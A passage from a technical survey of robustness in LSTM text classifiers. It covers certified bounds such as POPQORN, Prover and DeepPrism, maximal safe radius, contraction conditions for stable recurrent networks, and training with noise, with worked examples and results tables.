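where $m$ is the margin, $T$ the length, $p_{\max}$ the probability of the predicted class and $g$ the gain. With two classes, $p_{\max}$ follows directly from the margin, so it adds little. With more classes it can differ. Scores of 3, 2 and −5 give the same margin as scores of 3, 2 and 2, but the top class has a probability of 73% in the first case and 58% in the second.

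The coefficients should be fitted on one half of the reviews and evaluated on the other. If adding the gain does not change the AUC, divergence is not a useful error signal, even if its average differs between right and wrong predictions. The relationship between margin and error may also be curved, in which case the gain could appear useful only because a straight line fits that relationship badly. Comparing wrong and right predictions with nearly equal margins and lengths would guard against this.

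A positive $\beta_4$ would mean that misclassified texts are less stable than the margin suggests, and a negative one would mean that they are too stable, like "never a must-see film". These effects could cancel if some errors come from too much sensitivity and others from too little. Adding Hahn and colleagues' block sensitivity to the regression would help to separate them, because it estimates how sensitive the classifier should be on each text. Repeating the experiment with several networks trained from different starting weights would show whether the instability comes from the text or from one particular network.

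Small differences in average log gain are hard to detect without a large sample. With 75 misclassified and 425 correctly classified reviews, as in Wei and colleagues' experiment, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 0.35 standard deviations. The standard IMDb test set has 25,000 reviews, of which an LSTM with 88% accuracy would misclassify about 3,000. A study using the full test set could detect a difference of about 0.05 standard deviations with the same probability.

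## Proving how far a perturbed LSTM can move

A certified bound is a proved limit on how far the states or scores can move under every perturbation up to a stated size. If the scores cannot move far enough to overcome the margin, no such perturbation can change the label. Testing cannot guarantee this. Adding noise to a review a hundred times shows only the effects of those hundred perturbations. An attack searches more effectively, but it can still miss a harmful perturbation.

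The proved limit on how far the hidden state can move is usually much larger than the movement that any perturbation actually causes. Since 2019, work on certifying LSTMs has mainly aimed to reduce this gap.

### One step with intervals

Suppose that each number in a word's embedding may change by up to $\epsilon$, and that each entry of the previous hidden state may be off by up to $\rho$. The forget gate applies the sigmoid to the sum $a = W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f$. Entry $k$ of this sum can then change by at most

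$$\epsilon \sum_j |W_{f,kj}| + \rho \sum_j |U_{f,kj}| .$$

The sigmoid always increases, so applying it to the ends of the interval for $a$ gives the ends of the interval for the gate. For example, if $a$ lies between 1.73 and 2.94, the gate lies between 0.85 and 0.95. The same method gives intervals for the other gates and the candidate value.

The cell state is harder to bound because it contains products of gates and states. The simplest method multiplies the endpoints of the two factors' intervals in all four combinations and keeps the smallest and largest results. The resulting interval always contains the true product, but the method ignores that the same word determines several gates at once.

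A one-unit cell shows the cost. Let the input gate have the same weights and bias as the forget gate but with opposite signs, so that $i = 1 - f$. Let the old cell state and the candidate value both be 0.9. The new cell state is

$$0.9f + 0.9(1-f) = 0.9,$$

whatever the value of $f$. With $f$ between 0.85 and 0.95, interval arithmetic puts the first product between 0.765 and 0.855 and the second between 0.045 and 0.135. Their sum then lies between 0.81 and 0.99. To reach 0.99, the forget gate would have to be 0.95 in the first product and 0.85 in the second at the same moment. The next step starts from this wider interval and repeats the mistake:

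| Steps | True cell state | Interval for the cell state | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 to 0.99 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.73 to 1.08 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.42 to 1.62 | 1.20 |
| 50 | 0.9 | 0.30 to 2.56 | 2.26 |

### From lines to planes

Linear bounds reduce this error by keeping track of the gates' shared dependence on $a$. They enclose the sigmoid between two straight lines in $a$. In the example, the lower line is the chord between the two ends of the curve, and the upper line is the parallel tangent, 0.012 above the chord. When we add the two products, the slopes of the lines cancel, and the new cell state must lie between 0.889 and 0.911. This interval is about one eighth as wide as the one from interval arithmetic.

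In a working LSTM, the old cell state varies too, so the product depends on two changing quantities. Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *POPQORN*, therefore enclosed it between two planes:

$$\alpha_L\, a + \beta_L\, c + \gamma_L \;\le\; \sigma(a)\,c \;\le\; \alpha_U\, a + \beta_U\, c + \gamma_U$$

for all $a$ and $c$ in their ranges. The output gate times $\tanh(c)$ and the input gate times the candidate value get planes of their own. POPQORN, the program named in the title, finds the planes by gradient descent.

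It then works backwards from a class score, which is a weighted sum of the entries of the last hidden state. For an upper limit, it replaces each entry that has a positive weight with its upper plane and each entry that has a negative weight with its lower plane. The result is a linear expression in the quantities of the previous step, where the same replacement applies again. At the first word, only the embeddings are left:

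$$q_k \le \sum_t \omega_t \cdot x_t + d .$$

If every embedding can move by up to $\epsilon$, the right-hand side can rise by at most $\epsilon \sum_t \|\omega_t\|$. The planes at each step depend on the ranges of that step's gates and states, so the program has to calculate these ranges word by word, starting with the first, before it reaches the scores.

The label is certified if the lower limit for the predicted class is at least as high as the upper limit for every other class. A larger $\epsilon$ widens the ranges and loosens the planes, so no formula gives the largest $\epsilon$ that passes. POPQORN finds it by raising $\epsilon$ after each success and lowering it after each failure.

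### How large the proved distances are

Ko and colleagues measured the bounds mainly on images of handwritten digits, fed to their networks in 4, 7 or 14 pieces. They compared the distance that POPQORN proved safe with the smallest harmful perturbation an attack could find. The true limit lies between the two. The table gives the average of each for their LSTMs, measured as the length of the change to each piece.

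| LSTM | Proved safe | Estimated safe | Attack succeeded at | Attack divided by proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 pieces, 32 units | 0.232 | 0.830 | 1.332 | 5.7 |
| 4 pieces, 128 units | 0.249 | 1.323 | 1.938 | 7.8 |
| 7 pieces, 32 units | 0.140 | 0.729 | 1.073 | 7.7 |
| 14 pieces, 32 units | 0.059 | 0.669 | 0.909 | 15 |

With 32 units, the ratio rises from about 6 to 15 as the sequence grows from 4 to 14 steps, which is consistent with the excess building up from step to step. Part of the ratio may also come from the attack, which is not guaranteed to find the smallest harmful perturbation. All of these sequences are much shorter than the 500-token inputs to Wei and colleagues' classifier.

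The estimates in the middle column come from the Lipschitz constant. If a unit of perturbation can change the margin $m$ by at most $L$, no perturbation shorter than $m/L$ can change the label. The estimate uses the largest gradient found near the input as $L$, but a larger one may exist. One test used a plain recurrent network with 14 pieces and 64 units, and measured distances as sums of absolute changes. The average estimate was 2.60, but the attack succeeded at an average distance of 2.11, so the estimate must have been too high for some images.

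The proofs were also slow. On 16 graphics processors, 1,000 images took about four hours for LSTMs with 4 steps and a day for those with 14.

Ko and colleagues certified an LSTM that sorts questions by the type of answer they ask for. They perturbed one word's embedding at a time and kept the others fixed, which gives each word its own safe distance. The three words with the smallest distances included "name" in a question that the LSTM classified as "entity", and "mountain" in one it classified as "location". Ko and colleagues see this as a sign that the bounds can identify important words. A small proved distance can mean that the label depends strongly on the word, but it can also mean that the planes fit badly at that point in the sentence.

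### The maximal safe radius of a text

*Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (La Malfa, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applied these bounds to text on a larger scale. The maximal safe radius is the distance from a text to the nearest point in the embedding space with a different label, when only certain words may change. In the two-dimensional example of the first section, where the change was to the hidden state, the corresponding distance was $|z|/\|w\| = 0.36$. Finding the exact radius for a neural network is NP-hard, so La Malfa and colleagues computed lower and upper bounds on it.

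POPQORN proved a lower bound on the radius within which no change alters the label for an LSTM with 256 units, and a similar program, CNN-Cert, proved one for a convolutional network. The upper bound came from a search for actual replacement words that change the label, since the radius can't be larger than the distance to such a word. The search builds a tree in which the first level changes one word, the second two, and so on. It mostly explores the branches where replacements have lowered the classifier's confidence most, but sometimes tries neglected ones. Candidates come from the nearest 1,000 or 10,000 words, and a filter removes those that don't fit the grammar.

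The tests used four collections of texts: film reviews from IMDb, sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, and two sets of news items. The table gives the results for replacing a single word when words are represented by 50-dimensional GloVe embeddings, in which no two words are more than 7.07 apart. The averages for the proofs include both kinds of network, so they don't describe the LSTM alone.

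| Texts | Words used per text, at most | Average distance proved safe | Average distance to a successful replacement | Words with a successful replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb reviews | 100 | 0.13 | 0.39 | 5% |
| AG News | 49 | about 0.04 | 0.44 | 11% |
| Sentiment Treebank | 25 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 37% |
| NEWS | 14 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 34% |

La Malfa and colleagues also report much higher average upper bounds, such as 95% of the greatest possible distance for IMDb. Those averages use the greatest possible distance as the upper bound for every word without a successful replacement. The table's fourth column omits these words, which makes the gap easier to interpret, but the third column still covers all words.

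No replacement within the proved distance changes the label. In La Malfa and colleagues' illustration, "odd" is close enough to "strange" to be safe. At the distance of the successful replacement, at least one word changes the label, though others equally far away may not. "Timeless" lies between the two bounds, so the proof doesn't cover it, and one has to run the network to find out whether it changes the label. A correct proof can also have no practical use for word replacement. If no other word lies within 0.01 of the original, a safe distance of 0.01 covers only perturbations that don't correspond to any word.

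Some of the replacements expose faults in the classifier. When the search replaced "horrible" with "gratifying" and "horribly" with "decently" in "it's not horrible just horribly mediocre", a convolutional network changed its label from negative to positive, even though the new sentence is still unfavourable. But a small radius is not always a fault, since words with opposite meanings may have similar embeddings, as "good" and "bad" did earlier.

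The model assigned one AG News item to "sci-tech" with a confidence of only 0.53, and the search found a successful replacement for 47 of its 48 words. It found none for any of the 42 words in another item, where the model's confidence was 0.86. These are two selected examples, but they fit the earlier observation that a narrow margin makes a label easy to change.

### Word position and embedding size

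On both news datasets, the distances POPQORN proved for the LSTM were smallest for the first words of a text and rose towards the end. The convolutional network showed no such trend. La Malfa and colleagues conclude that LSTMs are less robust to changes in the first words because later steps amplify them. Donnelly and Roegiest's results suggest the opposite, since adding a few words to the end of a text changed many of their classifier's labels.

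Another possible explanation is that the bounds are loose. A change to the first word passes through every later step, and each step adds some excess to the bound, so the proved distance would be smaller for early words even if the LSTM responded equally to all of them. Comparing the two bounds at each position could test this. If early words are really more sensitive, successful replacements for them should also be closer to the original words.

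Ko and colleagues similarly found that, in an LSTM that reads a digit as a series of pen movements, later movements generally had larger safe distances. But in one drawing of a "1", the starting point also had a fairly large safe distance, so looseness alone can't explain the differences.

The size of the embedding has a large effect on the proved distance. La Malfa and colleagues trained convolutional networks on the Sentiment Treebank with embeddings learned for the task. When they raised the number of dimensions from 5 to 100, accuracy rose from 75.0% to 81.8%, but the average proved distance fell from 0.62 to 0.02. More dimensions give a worst-case perturbation more possible directions. On IMDb, the proved distance for some networks with small embeddings exceeded the diameter of the whole embedding space, so no replacement of the perturbed words could change the label.

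La Malfa and colleagues also tried counter-fitting, which moves synonyms closer together and antonyms further apart. On AG News, it doubled the average proved distance for 5-dimensional embeddings, from 0.072 to 0.145, but those classifiers labelled fewer than half of the items correctly, with four classes to choose from. With 50-dimensional GloVe embeddings, where accuracy was close to 90%, the distance rose only from 0.040 to 0.043. Allowing five words to change instead of one had a much larger effect, reducing the distance from 0.040 to 0.008.

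### Better planes

POPQORN's planes are slow to compute and not always the best available. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a faster program, Prover. To find a lower plane, Prover picks 100 random points in the rectangle of possible values for $a$ and $c$. It then solves a linear program for the plane that stays below the surface at these points and has the smallest total distance from the surface there. The plane may still rise above the surface between the points, so Prover calculates the greatest height by which it does so exactly, using the places where the derivatives are zero and the edges of the rectangle, and lowers the plane by that amount.

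The best plane for each product may not give the best bound on the scores, so Prover also divides the rectangle into four overlapping triangles and calculates another plane from points in each one. Each of the five planes is valid for the whole rectangle, and so is any weighted average of them. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights to raise the lower limit on the difference between the correct class's score and a rival's. Bounding this difference directly also gives a tighter result than bounding the two scores separately, because changes that affect both equally cancel out.

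Ryou and colleagues illustrate this with a single LSTM step that has two units and one input $x$ between −1.2 and 1.2. The sum inside every gate is $x$ for the first unit and $0.5x + 1$ for the second. The goal is to prove that the second unit's output is always higher. With single planes, Prover could show only that the difference is at least −0.11, which leaves open whether it can be negative. Weighted planes raised this lower bound to 0.01, which completed the proof. The smallest difference, calculated directly from the cell, is 0.10, at $x = 1.2$, so the first proof failed because its bound was too loose.

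Prover could handle speech-recognition LSTMs that were too large for POPQORN, and an LSTM with four layers of 256 units for motion-sensor data. Ryou and colleagues did not test it on text.

*Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does cover text. Its verifier, DeepPrism, chooses the upper and lower planes together with one linear program, whereas Prover chooses them separately with two. The planes and the four sides of the rectangle enclose a block with a slanted top and bottom. DeepPrism keeps this block small by minimising a weighted sum of its height at the centre and the tilt of the two planes. The volume depends only on this height, while less tilt reduces the surface area.

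Lin and colleagues ran both programs on the same LSTMs. The table shows the share of inputs each program certified with single planes and, in brackets, the running time, probably in seconds per input.

| Input | Size of the perturbation | Prover | DeepPrism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review text | 0.05 | 77% (22.2) | 84% (22.8) |
| Film-review text | 0.07 | 48% (23.3) | 59% (23.0) |
| Film-review text | 0.09 | 27% (25.3) | 28% (24.9) |
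| Digit images, 4 pieces | 0.012 | 45% (1.5) | 83% (1.8) |
| Digit images, 7 pieces | 0.012 | 14% (2.7) | 53% (3.0) |
| Spoken digits | −90 dB | 86% (21.7) | 88% (20.9) |
| Spoken commands | −90 dB | 14% (17.8) | 14% (15.0) |

For text and images, the perturbation size is the largest change to any one number in the input. For speech, −90 decibels means the noise reaches at most about 1/32,000 of the signal's peak. DeepPrism certified far more images than Prover, up to 11 percentage points more reviews, and hardly any more speech recordings. Lin and colleagues also list results for an older program, RNN-Guard, but its certified shares for text are probably a copying error, because they are identical to those for spoken digits.

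### When a proof fails

A proof can fail because a harmful perturbation exists, or because the bounds are too loose to rule one out. An experiment with the digit images shows how much loose bounds can matter. Lin and colleagues took one LSTM architecture with two layers of 32 units, allowed each number to change by up to 0.020, and varied only how DeepPrism divides the rectangle before combining planes. DeepPrism certified 7% of the images with two rectangles side by side, 20% with four triangles (as in Prover), 54% with four rectangles, and 64% with sixteen rectangles. Using sixteen rectangles took about twice as long as using two.

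Most of the images that the coarsest division failed to certify were therefore stable at this size of perturbation. The 36% that remained uncertified may not all be unstable, since a still finer division might certify some of them too. Only a perturbation that changes the label proves that an input is unstable. An uncertified review could be unstable, or it could just be long, since the bounds widen over more steps in a longer review.

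A proof can also fail because the margin is narrow, even if the hidden state hardly moves. Of the three invented reviews in the previous section, the misclassified sarcastic one would be the easiest to certify, because a proof shows only that the label can't change, not that the label is correct.

We can't tell from the certified shares whether misclassified texts are generally harder or easier to certify, because researchers, including Ryou and colleagues, usually test only inputs that the network classifies correctly. The same programs could certify misclassified reviews if one set them to prove that the predicted label doesn't change, rather than that it is correct. One could then compare the proved distances for right and wrong predictions with similar margins and lengths. This would be a worst-case version of the noise test proposed earlier, though differences in how loose the bounds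 are could still distort the result.

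## LSTMs constrained so that perturbations fade

The programs in the previous section take a finished LSTM and try to prove that a particular text keeps its label. Another approach is to restrict the weights during training, so that differences between states fade on every text. Miller and Hardt (2019), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, did this and measured how much accuracy it cost. They call a recurrent network stable if a step always brings two states closer together by at least a fixed factor when both receive the same input:

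$$\|F(s, x) - F(s', x)\| \le r\,\|s - s'\|, \qquad r < 1.$$

An LSTM is contractive if the Lipschitz constant of a step, with respect to the state, is at most some $r < 1$ for every word. Reading the same word from any two states then multiplies the distance between them by at most $r$.

### A limit on accumulated changes

Suppose that someone slightly changes every word of a text, and that each change by itself moves the new state by at most $e$. Let $d_t$ be the distance between the original and the altered state after word $t$. Contraction shrinks the old distance before the new change adds to it, so $d_t \le r\,d_{t-1} + e$. Starting from $d_0 = 0$ and applying this at every word gives

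$$d_T \le e\,(1 + r + r^2 + \dots + r^{T-1}) = e\,\frac{1 - r^T}{1 - r} < \frac{e}{1-r}.$$

For $r = 0.9$, the distance stays below $10e$ for text of any length. If $r$ were 1, the limit for a 500-token review would be $500e$.

*Robustness Analysis of Classification Using Recurrent Neural Networks with Perturbed Sequential Input* (Liu, Amini and colleagues, 2022) uses this bound to guarantee that a label stays the same. With two classes and a linear readout, the score can move by at most $\|w\|\,e/(1-r)$, so the label cannot change while this is less than $|z|$. In the two-dimensional example of the first section, the shortest change to the hidden state that changed the label had length 0.36. With $r = 0.9$, that label stays the same if $e$ is below 0.036.

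Liu and colleagues compare probabilities instead of scores. In their formula, they assume that with $m$ classes, the probabilities change by at most $1/\sqrt{m}$ times as much as the scores. This is wrong for five or more classes, because the factor can reach 1/2 when two classes each have a probability of about one half. The formula is therefore wrong for one of their two test datasets, which contains images of the ten digits. Comparing the scores directly avoids the problem.

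### The price in memory

If a single word is changed, the difference between the states shrinks by at least the factor $r$ with each word that follows. The table shows how much of the difference can remain.

| Factor $r$ | Limit on accumulated changes | Left after 10 words | Left after 50 words | Left after 200 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $10e$ | 35% | 0.5% | less than a millionth of 1% |
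| 0.99 | $100e$ | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 0.997 | $333e$ | 97% | 86% | 55% |

Contraction shrinks the effects of meaningful changes as well as noise. If a review begins "I did not enjoy this" and someone deletes "not", the state changes, as it should. With $r = 0.9$, at most 0.5% of that change is left 50 words later. To move the final score by 1, the deletion would initially have to change the state enough to move the score by 194. For an LSTM to keep half of the first word's effect after 200 words, $r$ must be at least 0.9965, and at that value the limit on accumulated noise is $289e$.

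Contraction also rules out the line of resting states that Maheswaranathan and colleagues found in sentiment classifiers, because a contracting network without input has only one resting state.

### A condition for LSTMs

A plain $\tanh$ network needs a limit on only one recurrent matrix to be contracting, but an LSTM needs limits on four. Write $\bar f$ for the highest value that any forget gate can reach on any text, and $\|U\|_\infty$ for the largest row sum of a matrix, adding up absolute values. The condition that Miller and Hardt prove sufficient is

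$$\|U_i\|_\infty,\ \|U_o\|_\infty < 1 - \bar f, \qquad \|U_c\|_\infty \le \tfrac14(1 - \bar f), \qquad \|U_f\|_\infty < (1 - \bar f)^2 .$$

The forget gate passes at most a fraction $\bar f$ of a change directly to the next cell state, so all the feedback through the hidden state together must add less than $1 - \bar f$. The condition divides this amount equally among the four matrices. The sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so the row sums for the input and output gates can be as large as $1 - \bar f$. The candidate value passes through $\tanh$, whose slope can reach 1, so its row sums are limited to $(1 - \bar f)/4$. The forget gate multiplies the old cell state, which can grow to $1/(1 - \bar f)$ because each step adds at most 1 to it, so the row sums of $U_f$ are limited to $(1 - \bar f)^2$.

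The limits become very tight as the forget gate opens:

| Highest forget gate $\bar f$ | Limit for $U_i$ and $U_o$ | Limit for $U_c$ | Limit for $U_f$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.0001 |

If a forget gate can reach 0.99, the recurrent weights must be almost zero. For the recurrent weights to be large enough to be useful, the forget gates must stay well below 1, which makes the LSTM lose its memory quickly.

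The condition is stricter than necessary. For the one-unit cell in the second section, which has a forget gate of 0.9, it limits the recurrent weight for the candidate value to 0.025. The cell's actual weight is 0.5, 20 times that limit, and the cell amplifies changes. But small changes would fade in that cell with any positive weight below 0.139.

The proof measures the distance between two states by their largest difference in any single entry. The Euclidean distance may grow at first, but the proof guarantees that it shrinks over a long enough run of steps. For an LSTM with 60 hidden dimensions and $r = 0.9$, 23 steps are enough.

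To enforce the condition, Miller and Hardt adjust the weights after every gradient update. They clip all input values to ±0.75 and the forget gate's biases to ±0.25. They scale down any row of the forget gate's input weights whose absolute values sum to more than 0.25, so that the sum equals 0.25, and do the same for its recurrent weights with a limit of 0.128. The sum inside the forget gate is then at most $0.25 \times 0.75 + 0.128 + 0.25 \approx 0.57$, which keeps the gate below 0.64. They limit the rows of the other recurrent matrices in the same way, to 0.36 for the input and output gates and 0.091 for the candidate value.

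With a gate below 0.64, at most 1.2% of a change remains on the direct path after ten words. The proven bound is much weaker. If all the weights are at their limits, its factor $r$ is 0.997, so the bound allows up to 86% of a change to remain after 50 words.

### Stable LSTMs on language tasks

Miller and Hardt trained plain recurrent networks and LSTMs, with and without the constraints, on four tasks. The first two were predicting the next word of Wikipedia articles and the next character of the Penn Treebank. The third was slot-filling, which means labeling each word of an airline query, for example "Boston" as the departure city. The fourth was predicting the next notes in Bach chorales. Perplexity is the number of equally likely words that would leave the same uncertainty about the next word.

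| Task and measure | Plain, unconstrained | Plain, stable | LSTM, unconstrained | LSTM, stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next word, perplexity (lower is better) | 146.7 | 143.5 | 95.7 | 113.2 |
| Next character, bits (lower is better) | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Slot-filling, F1 score (higher is better) | 94.7 | 94.7 | 95.1 | 94.6 |
| Bach chorales, negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | 8.9 | 8.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

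Making the LSTM stable hardly reduced its performance in slot-filling and music. In word prediction it lost about a third of its advantage over the unconstrained plain network, and in character prediction it lost all of it. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the stable networks, because Miller and Hardt chose the learning rate and other settings for the unconstrained networks and did not adjust them for the stable ones.

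Miller and Hardt argue that the gap in the language tasks is illusory because the unconstrained LSTMs are stable on real data. To test this, they ran the LSTMs on real inputs and searched for the pairs of states that moved apart the most. Over about 80 steps for characters and 100 for words, even the worst pairs they found came closer together. This fits the convergence after about 70 words that Laurent and von Brecht observed. However, a search can miss the worst pair, and an LSTM whose states converge over 100 words can remember far more than one whose forget gates stay below 0.64. The gap may therefore be a real effect of this particular condition, even if a weaker form of stability doesn't reduce performance. Miller and Hardt suggest that a weaker condition could narrow the gap.

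They also prove that a stable network can be replaced by one that sees only the last $k$ words, with hardly any change in predictions. They conclude that if a stable and an unconstrained network do equally well, either the task doesn't require long memory or the unconstrained network doesn't have it.

None of the four tasks is whole-text classification, and slot-filling is a poor substitute for it. In slot-filling, the label of "Boston" depends mostly on the words next to it, and the network outputs that label as soon as it reads the word. A review classifier that predicts from the last hidden state, however, has to retain information from the opening sentence until the end of the review.

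A different readout would remove much of this need. Suppose the classifier averages the hidden states over a 200-word review, as one of Donnelly and Roegiest's classifiers did with cell states. With $r = 0.9$, a changed word can move the average by up to $10e/200 = 0.05e$, whether it comes near the beginning or in the middle. In the last hidden state, the first word's effect would have disappeared. A strongly contracting LSTM could still use the whole review, but it couldn't connect two words that are far apart. *Stable Recurrent Models* doesn't test such a classifier.

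### A weaker condition from control theory

Yoshihara, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing AI System Resiliency*, study LSTMs that control machines, where a faulty sensor reading should not disturb the predictions for long. They prove a property called incremental input-to-state stability. For two copies of an LSTM with different starting states and inputs, it means

$$\|s_t - s'_t\| \le \beta\big(\|s_0 - s'_0\|,\, t\big) + \gamma\big(\max_k \|x_k - x'_k\|\big).$$

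The function $\beta$ falls to zero over time, and $\gamma$ is zero if the inputs are the same. The two texts are the same after the replaced word, so if we count time from there, $\gamma$ is zero and the difference between the states must fade.

Their theorem guarantees this if a 2 × 2 matrix has a spectral radius (the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues) below 1. For an LSTM with one layer, the matrix is

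$$\begin{pmatrix} \bar f & \alpha \\ \bar o\,\bar f & \bar o\,\alpha + \tfrac14 \tanh(\bar c)\,\|U_o\| \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \alpha = \tfrac14\,\bar c\,\|U_f\| + \bar i\,\|U_c\| + \tfrac14\,\bar g\,\|U_i\| .$$

A bar marks the highest value that a gate, the cell state or the candidate $g$ can reach. The norms are largest singular values. The matrix replaces each of the four blocks of the Jacobian in the second section with an upper limit. Because it tracks the memory and the hidden state separately, it can give a tighter result. For the weight limits that Miller and Hardt enforce, the same calculation with row sums gives a long-run factor of 0.94 per step instead of 0.997.

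Terzi and colleagues (2021) used the same matrix in an earlier condition, but they calculated the highest gate values as if the hidden state could reach 1. Yoshihara and colleagues correct this by noting that the highest gate values limit the cell state, which in turn limits the hidden state to $\bar o \tanh(\bar c)$, a value below 1. They then recalculate the highest gate values with this lower limit, and they can repeat the procedure any number of times. Each round lowers the spectral radius or leaves it unchanged. The starting state must lie within the smaller limits, as it does when an LSTM starts from zero.

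A one-unit cell shows the effect. Its forget gate is $\sigma(1 + h)$, its input and output gates are 0.5, and its candidate value depends only on the word and stays between −0.46 and 0.46. If $h$ could reach 1, the forget gate could reach 0.88 and the cell state 1.94. With these bounds the spectral radius is 1.12, so the earlier condition fails. But with a cell state of at most 1.94, $h$ cannot exceed 0.48. This limits the forget gate to 0.81 and the cell state to 1.25, which lowers the spectral radius to 0.97 and proves that the same cell is stable.

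Yoshihara and colleagues tested the method on 20 small LSTMs with random weights. Twenty rounds of correction lowered the spectral radius by 32% on average, and all 20 networks then met the condition. They also trained LSTMs to predict the water level in a system of two tanks, with a penalty whenever the spectral radius exceeded $1 - \varepsilon$. As they raised $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.5, the networks tended to recover faster from a disturbance but predicted the water level less accurately. Yoshihara and colleagues expect this loss of accuracy to be a greater problem in tasks that depend on long memory. They did not test the method on text.

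### Noise during training

Training with noise can make a network more stable without any limit on its weights. In *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020) trained plain recurrent networks with 20 $\tanh$ units, not LSTMs, to recognise strings of letters that follow simple rules, such as containing an even number of a's. During training, they added random noise to the sum inside each $\tanh$, in proportion to the unit's previous value. Such noise barely changes the output of a saturated unit, so training pushed the active units to values near −1 or 1, and the hidden states gathered in a few tight clusters, eight in one of the tasks.

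Oliva and Lago-Fernández then placed the network in one of these clusters, added noise to its state and let it continue reading. Within a few steps, the state returned to the cluster it would have been in without the noise. The networks also remained 100% accurate on strings of a million symbols, although they were trained on strings of at most 100. One task was to recognise strings that begin with b and end with a, so the network had to remember the first symbol throughout. A standard LSTM trained without this noise began to fail on much shorter strings.

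Networks with clustered states are stable and also have long memory, a combination that is impossible in a contracting network. In a contracting network, any two states must move closer together, including those that record whether the input began with "a" or "b". In a clustered network, this happens only to states in the same cluster, so a small disturbance fades, but a different first symbol leads to a different cluster and has a permanent effect. It is uncertain whether a sentiment classifier could work this way, because it would have to store degrees of approval in a limited number of clusters.

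Lim, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Noisy Recurrent Neural Networks*, explain mathematically why noise has a stabilising effect. They add noise of size $\epsilon$ to the hidden state during training and switch it off afterwards. For small $\epsilon$, the average loss is approximately the ordinary loss plus a penalty. For a linear two-class readout and independent noise of equal size in every hidden dimension at each step, the main part of this penalty is proportional to

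$$\epsilon^2\, p\,(1-p) \sum_{t} \big\|w^{\top} \Phi_{T,t}\big\|^2 ,$$

where $\Phi_{T,t}$ is the product of the Jacobians from step $t$ to the end and $p$ is the predicted probability of one class. The norm is the gain from a disturbance at step $t$ to the final score, in the most harmful direction. Changes that the readout ignores cost nothing, whereas contraction suppresses them too. As in adversarial training, greater confidence can lower the penalty without lowering the gain.

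Lim and colleagues tested their networks on images of digits, read one pixel at a time over 784 steps. On clean images, the network trained with noise classified 99.1% correctly and its counterpart trained without noise 99.2%. With strong random noise on the pixels, the figures were 73.5% and 47.1%, and with the strongest worst-case perturbations they were 70.6% and 37.1%. Lim and colleagues report that training noise lowers accuracy on clean images if it is too strong, and they warn that it could also impair long-term memory. They did not test their networks on text.

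### A contracting state-space classifier

The same bound applies to state-space models, which also update a state at every word. Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, proves it for a small linear classifier that labels online comments as toxic or harmless. Its state follows $x_t = A x_{t-1} + B u_t$, where $u_t$ is the embedding of word $t$. If the largest row sum of $A$ is below 1 and every number in the embeddings may change by up to $\delta$, no entry of the state can move by more than

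$$\frac{\delta\,\|B\|_\infty}{1 - \|A\|_\infty}.$$

This is $e/(1-r)$ again, with $r = \|A\|_\infty$ and $e = \delta\,\|B\|_\infty$. The condition is sufficient for a bound that doesn't depend on the length of the text, but it isn't necessary, although Thapliyal says it is. For example, the 2 × 2 matrix in the section on hidden dimensions, with 0.9 on the diagonal and a coupling of 2, has a row sum of 2.9, and every change still fades.

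During training, a penalty lowered the row sum from 1.091 to 0.999. The table shows the share of correctly classified comments whose label the method could certify.

| Largest change to each number | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 41.0% | 59.2% |
| 0.0005 | 9.7% | 36.9% |
| 0.001 | 0.3% | 25.7% |

Even the largest of these changes is small, covering only the distance between the closest pairs of synonyms in the embedding space. The proof doesn't cover models with gates or other non-linear parts.

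Accuracy stayed level or rose slightly as Thapliyal strengthened the penalty. The factor of 0.999 may explain this. The comments had at most 64 words, and up to 94% of a change can remain after 64 steps, so the classifier hardly had to lose any memory. The limit on accumulated changes still fell from about $2{,}900e$ to $62e$ over 64 words. A factor of 0.9 would lower it to just under $10e$, but then at most 0.1% of the first word's effect could reach the end of a 64-word comment.
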